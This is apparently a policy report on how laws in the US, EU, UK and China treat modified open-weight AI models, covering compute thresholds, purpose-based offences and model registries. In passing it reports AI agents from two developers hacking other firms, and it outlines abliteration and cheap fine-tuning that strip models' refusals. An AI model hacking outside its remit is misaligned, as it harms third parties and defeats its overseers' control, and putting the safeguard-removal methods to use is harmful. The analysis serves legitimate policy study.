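Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service's *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If developers keep releasing open-weight models at the 2026 pace, several generations could come out in those 18 months.

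Critics have claimed that the draft would make developers liable for versions of their models that other people fine-tune. The sponsors' announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention fine-tuned versions or open weights. Hashim and colleagues describe a rule that would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties".

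Such a rule would clearly cover a company whose own model broke into another firm's systems during a test. It fits less well when a criminal uses a stripped model for an attack, because the criminal intends the attack. A model that a stranger has retrained also may not count as the developer's. The critics' reading is possible if the bill defines a developer's models to include derivatives, but neither description of the bill confirms that it does.

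### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

Defenders of open models argue that the law should give each duty to whoever knows about the risk and can act on it. Moonshot, for example, couldn't have known what Cursor would train Kimi K2.5 to do, and it couldn't inspect the result. Williams and colleagues partly agree, since they doubt that original developers can predict or address the risks of every possible modification. If developers were held responsible for everything others did with their weights, cautious developers would stop publishing them.

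However, developers can foresee that somebody will remove a model's safeguards, even if they can't predict the particular modification, because many models with their safeguards removed are already online. Developers also have complete control when they decide whether to publish. The principle therefore supports requiring the original developer to assess the model as though its refusals were already gone. It gives much less support to holding the developer liable for an ability that a modifier added later.

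A modifier's share of responsibility depends on how much the modification adds, which varies a great deal. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards added little to what a skilled attacker could already do with the model, so most of the responsibility in that case belongs with its developer, Z.ai. When someone fine-tunes an image generator on photographs of a private individual, most of the responsibility belongs with the modifier. A law that regulated only developers or only modifiers would miss the party most responsible in one of these cases.

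A government may also have no power over the party with the most control if that party is in another country. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a critique of the Californian bill SB 1047, noted that two of the three strongest open models at the time came from Chinese companies, and only Meta's Llama 3 came from California. The bill aimed to prevent the release of large models until someone had confirmed they were safe, but it couldn't have stopped a release in China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

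The same limit applies to federal law. American regulators could impose duties on Cursor far more easily than on Moonshot. A country that imports most of its base models therefore has a stronger reason than a country that produces them to regulate modifiers and operators, even if the original developer would be the better target in principle.

### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means blocking publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights are speech, a law that requires permission to publish them is a prior restraint. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a mathematician challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software, gives the objection some support. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges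 held that source code can be protected expression and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rule before the judges settled the question.

Weights are harder to classify as expression than source code is. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, but nobody can learn an argument by reading a file of a trillion numbers. A government could argue that it was regulating what the file does, not what it expresses. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's answers are made of words.

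In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These might resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof. A regulator could follow the same procedure for weights. That would answer much of the First Amendment objection to licensing, although a judge might need longer to assess a model than a film.

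On this reasoning, some of the American proposals could survive a challenge more easily than others. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for approval, so the regulator could stop a release by delaying its decision. The SAFE AI Act would give the government power to block particular models, so a developer could publish unless the government acted. The Senate negotiators' plan allowed a court challenge, but the company would have had to bring it.

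Requiring modifiers to get permission before they publish would be harder to defend than requiring it of a few large developers. The rule would cover thousands of academics and hobbyists, most of whom pose little danger and couldn't afford to fight a refusal. Requiring modifiers only to register would be easier to defend, because they could publish without waiting for official approval.

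## When does modifying a model bring legal duties?

Modifying a model rarely brings duties under the AI laws of late 2026, because those laws mostly depend on how much computing power (compute) went into training, and most modifications use very little. In the EU, modifiers normally become responsible for a model only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into its original training. California regulates developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and New York and Illinois have adopted California's definition. Some criminal laws depend instead on what a model is for. They can cover a modification that takes an hour on a home computer, but they don't cover models with no single purpose, including most models whose safeguards have been removed.

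### The one-third test in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market under its own name. Uploading weights to a hosting platform counts as putting them on the market, and the uploader, not the platform, is the provider. But the Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

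Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Few modifiers could measure such a change, so the Commission adds a rule of thumb that a change is significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

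The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on the same million documents takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many weights. If the threshold were a fixed number of operations, people modifying large models would reach it sooner than people making the same changes to small ones.

For many language models, the guidelines use the same estimate as the previous section, six operations per weight per token. With $P$ weights and $D$ training tokens, the number of operations $C$ is given by the formula

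$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The table shows how much further training someone could do before reaching a third of that, assuming a data-centre chip that runs at 400 trillion operations a second.

| Tokens used to fine-tune the model | Operations | Share of original training | Time on one chip |
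|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 1/15,000 | 12 days |
| 100 billion | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 1/150 | 3.3 years |
| 5 trillion | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 1/3 | 166 years |

A billion tokens is a large amount for a specialist model, and five trillion is more text than most organisations could collect, let alone pay to train on. Composer 2 is one of the few known derivatives that would clearly pass the test, as Cursor reportedly used about three times the base model's compute to develop it.

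The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently bring legal duties. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects it to cover more modifiers as they use more compute. In its summary of the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

### When the modifier doesn't know the original compute

A modifier can't calculate a third of an unknown number. If the original developer hasn't disclosed its training compute and the modifier can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed value. That value depends on two other thresholds in the EU rules. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The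 substitute is a third of whichever threshold applies to the original model:

$$\frac{10^{23}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{22} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{10^{25}}{3} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

These values can be far stricter than the ordinary test. The 70-billion-weight model falls below $10^{25}$ operations, so the lower value of $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ would normally apply to it. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure would therefore become a provider after training on about 79 billion tokens, whereas one who knows it would become a provider after 5 trillion, 63 times as many.

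The Act does little to help modifiers find the original model's training compute. Providers must record their computational resources in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities. They give separate documentation to companies that build on the model. The Commission's summary of its required contents includes items such as intended tasks, technical specifications and training data, but not training compute. Many developers publish the number of weights and training tokens anyway, which is enough for an estimate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, but the formula suits only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time, so a modifier who put the total into the formula would overestimate the original compute and might wrongly conclude that the modification was too small to count.

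### Merging, distillation and long chains

The one-third test works best for a single modifier who trains a single base model, and a chain of modifiers is harder to assess. Suppose five companies train the same model in turn, each using 30% of the compute that went into the first version. None of them has passed the one-third mark, even though together they have used one and a half times the original compute and the final model may have little in common with the first.

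Merging takes almost no compute, so a person who merges models would ordinarily use far less than a third of the original model's training compute. But for the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines count the compute behind all the weights that went into the merge. A hobbyist could merge two separately trained models on a home computer in an afternoon. If each model had taken $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, the total would be $1.26 \times 10^{25}$, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk.

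People usually merge models that descend from the same base, because averaging the weights of unrelated models tends to produce nonsense. The guidelines don't say whether to count the shared base once or twice. Counting it once makes more sense, since its developer trained it only once. It is also unclear whether the second parent's training counts as part of the "modification". If it does, the hobbyist meets the one-third test after all and becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, which the Commission probably didn't intend.

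For distillation, the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. They do count the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including answers that the developer later throws away. Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each from a teacher with a trillion weights. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so the answers add

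$$2 \times 10^{12} \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) = 3.2 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, or about 0.3% of the systemic-risk threshold. The student may gain much of the teacher's ability while its official total barely changes. However, a developer that trains a student from scratch is the provider of a new model, not a modifier, so it has a provider's ordinary duties as long as the student counts as general-purpose.

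When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it is hard to say who modified it, because the customer chooses the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. If so, the developer would often be responsible, which is reasonable because the customer can't inspect the result.

### What a European modifier has to do

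A modifier that becomes a provider has to document the changes, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties cover only the modification. A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model on European court records, for example, would describe the court records but not the text the Chinese developer used to train the base model. A modifier based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

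Someone who releases the new model free of charge under an open licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but still has to meet the copyright and data-summary duties. The Commission interprets "open" fairly strictly. A ban on commercial use disqualifies a licence, but narrow safety restrictions may not.

The duties are much heavier if the base model poses systemic risk. The Act then presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the risk.

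A company can also become a provider without changing any weights. Suppose the Korean developer in the first section's invented chain had clearly excluded the EU when it released its model. A company that obtained the model outside the EU and built it into a product for European customers would then be the model's provider. The amount of training compute would not matter, because the rule is meant to ensure that somebody answers for every general-purpose model used in Europe.

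### Could the Commission pursue a small modification?

The one-third figure is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls significant change the core test and treats the compute figure as an indication. On that reading, the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if the work took only a minute.

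The argument is plausible, but the Commission has weakened it. In its summary, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning will bring no provider duties. A modifier who relied on this would have good grounds to contest a fine. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its compute, but that wouldn't settle whether the person who modified it was a provider.

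The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A unit of that size could examine only a tiny fraction of the derivatives on Hugging Face.

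The reported work of the Commission's AI Office has so far concerned model developers. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) discusses in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

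The one-third test appears not to have changed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on general-purpose AI as published on 18 July 2026, but the Commission's original is dated 18 July 2025, so the year is probably a mistake.

### SB 1047's two kinds of derivative

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), addressed derivatives in more detail than any later state law. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have regulated "covered models", initially those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

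Under SB 1047, a developer who trained an existing model further would have become responsible for the result after using $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. For a base model right at the $10^{26}$ threshold, this was 30% of the original compute, close to the figure the EU later chose. Because SB 1047 used a fixed number, the share shrank as base models grew, and it was only 6% for a base model trained with $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

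Smaller modifications, such as stripping a model's safeguards, would have produced a "covered model derivative", and the bill addressed these mainly through duties on the original developer. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the risks of later modifications. It could not have released the base model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm.

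Read literally, the definition oddly left out the cheap fine-tuning that people use to remove refusals. It included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning". It also included copies fine-tuned with up to $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations but, as worded, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used above, $10 million buys about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, so this part of the definition covered only a narrow band of extremely expensive fine-tuning.

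The drafters probably repeated the cost condition from the definition of a covered model by mistake. They clearly had stripped models in mind, because they defined post-training modification to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior of the model". A court might have taken that intent into account. But under the bill's literal wording, removing refusals by editing the weights directly could have produced a derivative, while removing them with $200 of fine-tuning might not have.

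### How California, New York and Illinois count fine-tuning

After the veto, Newsom convened experts to propose a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The law that followed, SB 53, is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and it has no category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting both initial training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer.

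This rule mainly stops a company from splitting its training into stages to stay below the threshold. If a company trains a model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations and then adds $3 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning, the total is $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the law applies.

The result is less clear if a second company does the extra training. The finished model's training still totals $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and neither company has. On the most natural reading, the model would be a frontier model in California, but neither company would be a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would be a provider because it used 37.5% as much compute as the first.

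Another reading would add the base model's training compute to the modifier's total. Anyone who fine-tuned an open-weight model above the threshold would then become a frontier developer, even a student who trained it for an hour. The legislature is unlikely to have meant this, since it said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

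Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide when one of their own models has changed enough to need a new public report. Each company can therefore largely set its own standard for a substantial modification, and the law doesn't require it to apply that standard to versions of the model made by others.

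New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version legislators first passed in 2025 treated a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", in the New York State Senate's wording, as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its definition of distillation covered any use of a larger model, or of its answers, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Without that clause, a company could get close to a frontier model's performance with a small fraction of the compute and stay outside the law.

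The clause would have been difficult to enforce because distillation is hard to prove, and a regulator would also have had to show that the student's abilities were "similar or equivalent". The legislature removed the clause in an amendment that brought New York's definitions into line with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same wording on fine-tuning as SB 53.

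According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That reassures most businesses, but the list does not include fine-tuning. A company that retrains a large open-weight model has to argue that it falls outside the definition because it hasn't itself used $10^{26}$ operations.

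Illinois used the same formula in SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But these audits cover the developers' own compliance, not what others do with their weights.

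| Law | Status in December 2026 | How it treats modification | How it treats distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | Modifier usually becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | Excludes the teacher's training; counts generation of non-public data |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | New covered model at $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and $10 million; original developer plans for lesser changes | Not in its definitions |
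| RAISE Act (New York), original version | Amended before taking effect | No separate limit for fine-tuning | Covered above $5 million in compute |
| SB 53 (California), amended RAISE Act, SB 315 (Illinois) | California's in force; the others begin in 2027 | Fine-tuning counts towards a total of $10^{26}$ operations | Not in their definitions |

The 70-billion-weight model would reach only about a sixteenth of the American threshold, so neither it nor any ordinary derivative would fall under the three state laws. The EU, however, would regulate the model's original developer.

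### Why compute is a poor measure of danger

Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that it would fall below any practical compute threshold. "Abliteration", for example, needs no training in the usual sense. The modifier runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals, and adjusts the weights so the model can no longer produce that pattern.

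For a model with 70 billion weights, running 1,000 requests of 100 tokens each would take about

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^5 = 1.4 \times 10^{16}$$

operations. A single data-centre chip could do this in about 35 seconds. It is roughly 150 million times less than the EU's one-third mark for the same model.

Other dangerous modifications also take little compute. O'Brien and colleagues retrained filtered models on the biology missing from their original training data, and the largest of these attacks took about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The lower of the EU's two substitute values is nearly 3,000 times larger.

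The same mismatch occurs with image generators. One of the Commission's examples is an image model with a billion weights that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. A modifier would need about 67,000 chip-hours to reach a third of that, which is more than seven years on a single chip of the same kind. But someone with a folder of photographs and a gaming computer can train an adapter in about an hour to generate images of a particular woman.

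Lowering the threshold enough to catch these modifications would also catch nearly everyone else who modifies a model. If a legislature set it at $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, anyone who fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight model on more than 33,000 tokens, about the length of a novella, would take on a provider's duties. Based on Hugging Face's totals for 2026, the rule would cover roughly 500 models for each one tagged as having its safeguards removed. Most would be translation tools, medical assistants, compressed copies and student projects.

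A high compute threshold is defensible for general duties such as writing documentation and evaluating risks. Those duties are useful when a company has built something substantially new, and compute is a reasonable guide to whether it has. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against chip records. A test based on abilities would require someone to evaluate each model first.

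Even for this purpose, compute is becoming less reliable. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do and has said it will look for other criteria. Better training methods let developers achieve more with the same number of operations. Adding software around a model, or giving it more time to reason when answering, can also make it more capable without adding to its training compute. Distillation is the largest gap, because the student model benefits from compute that the law attributes to the teacher model.

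The argument for a compute threshold fails if a government relies on it to control models stripped of their safeguards. The threshold applies to modifiers with large budgets, who are easier to find, have more to lose and are probably less likely to remove safeguards for criminal use.

### Laws that depend on a model's purpose

A law can instead depend on what someone made or adapted the model to do. Britain's offence on child abuse image generators, which the government introduced in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, applies to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply something made or adapted for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition includes electronic information as well as complete programs, so a small adapter file can qualify even though it does nothing without its base model.

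The offence does not depend on the number of operations used or the size of the company. It covers a person who trained an adapter at home and someone who only downloaded one. It does not cover a Brazilian researcher who fine-tunes a model on medical texts.

Laws on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, differ in whether they address the tool, the image or the person who asks for it:

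- Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the British government announced that it would also ban making and supplying the tools.
- In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act.
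- In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires online platforms to remove them on request. It regulates the images, not the models that produce them.

The EU AI Act may leave a gap for derivatives because its bans apply to AI systems, such as apps, rather than to the models inside them. A person who publishes only an adapter could argue that a file of weights is not a system until somebody adds software to run it. The British offence on child abuse images avoids this argument by covering the file itself. The American law would apply to the adapter's maker only if that person also published the images.

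Purpose can also matter under cybercrime law. Since 2008, Britain's Computer Misuse Act has made it an offence to make or supply a program or data intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply it believing it is likely to be used that way. A seller who advertises a stripped model to criminals as a tool for writing malware could already fall under this offence. The seller of Luciferus, the service Sophos found on a hacking forum, would be an obvious candidate for investigation if British police could reach them.

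### What purpose-based laws miss

Prosecutors have to prove what a model is for, which is easy only when its maker has advertised its purpose. Many makers of the image models that Hawkins and colleagues studied had done so. After a few prosecutions, makers could upload the same files under a neutral name. Even without a label, a model adapted to draw one real woman is suspicious, particularly if the training data contain sexual images, but prosecutors would need an expert to test it.

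A stripped language model is much harder to classify, because a criminal can use it to write malware and a security consultant can use the same weights to test a hospital's defences. 10a Labs classified 75% of the applications built on stripped models as ambiguous. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it would probably acquit most of their makers.

General-purpose tools can also cause serious harm without having a harmful purpose. Users produced sexualised deepfakes with Grok, an official chatbot that its maker could describe as an ordinary assistant. A law based only on a model's purpose would do little to address those deepfakes or Z.ai's decision to publish the weights of GLM-5.3.

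Such laws can also deter legitimate work. A developer that tests whether its image model can produce child abuse images risks creating illegal images. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations, including AI developers and child-protection charities, carry out these tests. An independent researcher without authorisation would still face a legal risk.

The law could also impose duties on people who remove a model's safeguards. In the scheme that Williams and colleagues sketch, a modifier takes on duties after knowingly making a significant change to the safeguards. A regulator wouldn't have to measure compute or prove a criminal purpose, and someone who weakened a model's refusals by accident would not be covered. Models tagged as having had their safeguards removed would be easy cases. But the duty would apply to security consultants as well as criminals,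 so it would have to be light enough for a consultant to meet. Makers of these models could also delete the tags, and the regulator would then have to test each model to see whether it still refuses harmful requests.

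## Could derivative models be registered?

A government could register the derivative models that companies offer to the public, and China already does this. The existing registers in China, the EU and New York don't cover the much larger number of derivatives that people publish as files or run privately. The best-known proposals for a national register mainly concern companies that train large models, and don't make clear what someone who modifies a model would have to do.

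### What a developer would file

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed a register of models with abilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Each developer would describe its model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not have to hand over the weights or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register and keep the entries confidential.

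Hadfield also worked on a more detailed design, which McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, set out. A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The entry would include:

- the developer's legal name, address and emergency contact
- the model's size and training compute, each accurate to within 10%
- the amount and type of training data, but not its source
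- which parts of the model are open, and under what licence
- a general description of the architecture, hardware and security
- the results of the developer's own tests, and how it monitors the model after release.

The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. A national agency would keep most of each entry confidential, but anyone could check on a public website whether a model was registered. Developers wouldn't need the agency's approval.

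Both proposals rely mainly on customers for enforcement. Hadfield and colleagues would make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a developer that failed to register would lose its market. McKernon and colleagues compare this to the American rule that pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled substance comes from a licensed practitioner. They want companies that make phones, search engines and software to demand proof of registration from their suppliers, with fines for businesses that don't. They don't expect governments to prosecute every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

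This could work well for large suppliers, but a customer can check only a model's name. Two of the shadow APIs in the first section sold a small open-weight model as GPT-5. A cautious customer would have looked up GPT-5, found it on the register and carried on. McKernon and colleagues would also require checks only for models above the registration threshold, and a customer who knows nothing about a model's training can't tell whether it is one of them. In practice, the customer would have to rely on a guarantee from the seller.

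### Would the proposals cover derivatives?

Hadfield and colleagues don't discuss fine-tuning, so their proposal leaves open whether a new version would count as registered if someone outside the company retrained its registered model.

McKernon and colleagues discuss modified versions only when the original developer makes them. They would let a developer group similar models into a family and file a full entry only for the most capable. A later version would need its own full entry if it exceeded the best in the family by about 20% in size, training compute, training data or some dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. A version without refusals has the same number of weights as the original and almost the same training compute, so the developer could probably register it by name alone. The threshold for dangerous abilities might require a full entry for some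 modified versions, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that reliable tests of these abilities don't yet exist.

Read literally, their thresholds would also cover many outside modifiers. A model would qualify if its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, and so would any fine-tuned version of it. The threshold falls to $10^{23}$ operations for models shown to make cyberattacks or biological weapons easier, which would probably cover GLM-5.3 and its stripped versions. But every developer on the register would need a "legally recognizable entity", such as a company, so a student working alone might be unable to register.

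Williams and colleagues designed their registration duty for modifiers, so it avoids some of these problems. Modifiers would state which model they had changed, how they had changed it and how they intended to use the result. The regulator could exempt modifiers if the original developer had shown that the base model couldn't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

### China's filing and registration system

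In China, a company must complete a full filing (*bei'an*) for a generative AI model that it offers to the public, but needs only a lighter registration (*dengji*) with a local office if its app directly calls someone else's filed model. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The authorities completed 1,017 cases in the ten months between.

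An app must display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses, prominently or on its product page. This lets users see which model is behind an app that calls a model directly. Cursor's customers couldn't see which model was behind Composer 2 when it came out.

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, shows how much work a full filing takes. The company submits a security assessment, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts with and without the extra content filters, so they can see how the model behaves on its own. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model, then pass the case to the national regulator for a second review. The lighter registration doesn't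 require a security assessment, but officials still review it before issuing a number.

Full filing is therefore closer to licensing than to registration. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Officials could test a model several times and have the company retrain it until they were satisfied. A company couldn't exactly fail, but passing could take a long time. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, described the system as mere registration, while the policy researcher Matt Sheehan thought regulators treated it more like licensing. The repeated testing before launch supports Sheehan's view.

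A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers the result to the Chinese public probably needs a full filing, because it isn't calling the filed model directly. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* gives foreign companies the same advice. It is less clear whether a company needs a full filing if it runs an unmodified open-weight model on its own servers. Sabio thinks it probably does, but ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* groups such models with services that use an API.

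Derivatives that offer no public service mostly fall outside the system. *平衡与发展*, by the lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), explains that the rules cover services for the public in China and exclude research and internal use. A hospital could fine-tune a model for its own staff without filing it. A hobbyist who only uploads weights probably wouldn't have to file them either, since a file isn't a service. China therefore has only 2,200 entries, while Hugging Face has more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone.

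Some Chinese institutions keep their own records of derivatives. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a registration form for campus AI projects, covers both unfinished projects and finished services. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model must give the base model's name, website and government filing number, if it has one. They must also say whether the base model is Chinese or foreign, and whether they got it through a commercial deal or as a free open release. A modifier could answer these questions in a few minutes. But the form doesn't ask for a hash of the base model, so the university has to rely on the name given.

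### The EU and New York registers

The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which it defines mainly by their use, such as in critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement or migration. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as primarily a contact directory. A derivative model would be registered only as part of a system for a high-risk use, so a general-purpose model with its safeguards removed would normally be left out, however dangerous it was.

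New York has opened registration for large frontier developers before the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Moonshot's customers, hobbyists and most start-ups that modify models would have no reason to register. The register will help officials contact the largest original developers, but not the people who build on their models.

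### Altered drugs, modified aircraft and traceable food

Regulators in other industries already deal with companies that alter someone else's product. A company that wants to sell a generic drug in the United States, for example, must show that the drug has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength as the original. In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for major ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly require developers who modify a base model to show that the new model meets the same safety benchmarks.

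But making tablets takes materials and a factory, and most patients get them from pharmacies that regulators can inspect. Someone who has modified a model can make a million copies at almost no cost. Chemists can also measure whether two tablets contain the same ingredient, whereas a model that passes a thousand safety tests can still give a dangerous answer to a question that wasn't tested.

Anyone who alters a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. It makes sense to test a modified AI model as a whole too, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. The aircraft comparison is much less useful for enforcement. An aircraft is expensive, has its own registration number and must land at airports, where an inspector can ground it. Copies of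 a model have no individual numbers, and nobody can stop people from running them on home computers.

European suppliers of chemicals that can be used in bombs must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Buyers who run out have to go back to a supplier and be checked again. Someone who downloads a model can keep using it without going back, and can give copies to people its supplier would have turned away.

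EU food companies must record who supplied each product and which businesses bought it. The first requirement would work for open-weight models, because a modifier can record which base model it used, and the record remains correct however many copies people make. But the modifier can't know everyone who receives a copy, so a regulator could trace a dangerous model back to its source and still be unable to recall it.

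### Four modifiers

Suppose a country requires anyone who modifies a powerful open-weight model to register the new version before using or sharing it, and bans everyone from using unregistered versions. Each registry entry lists the modifier, the base model, the change and the intended use.

A hospital that fine-tunes the model to summarise patient records would almost certainly comply, because it has lawyers, already deals with regulators and has little to gain from breaking the rule. The regulator would then know which base model the hospital uses and whom to call. If researchers later discovered that the base model often confused two drugs, the regulator could warn the hospital the same day. A hosting platform could not do this, because the hospital never uploaded its version.

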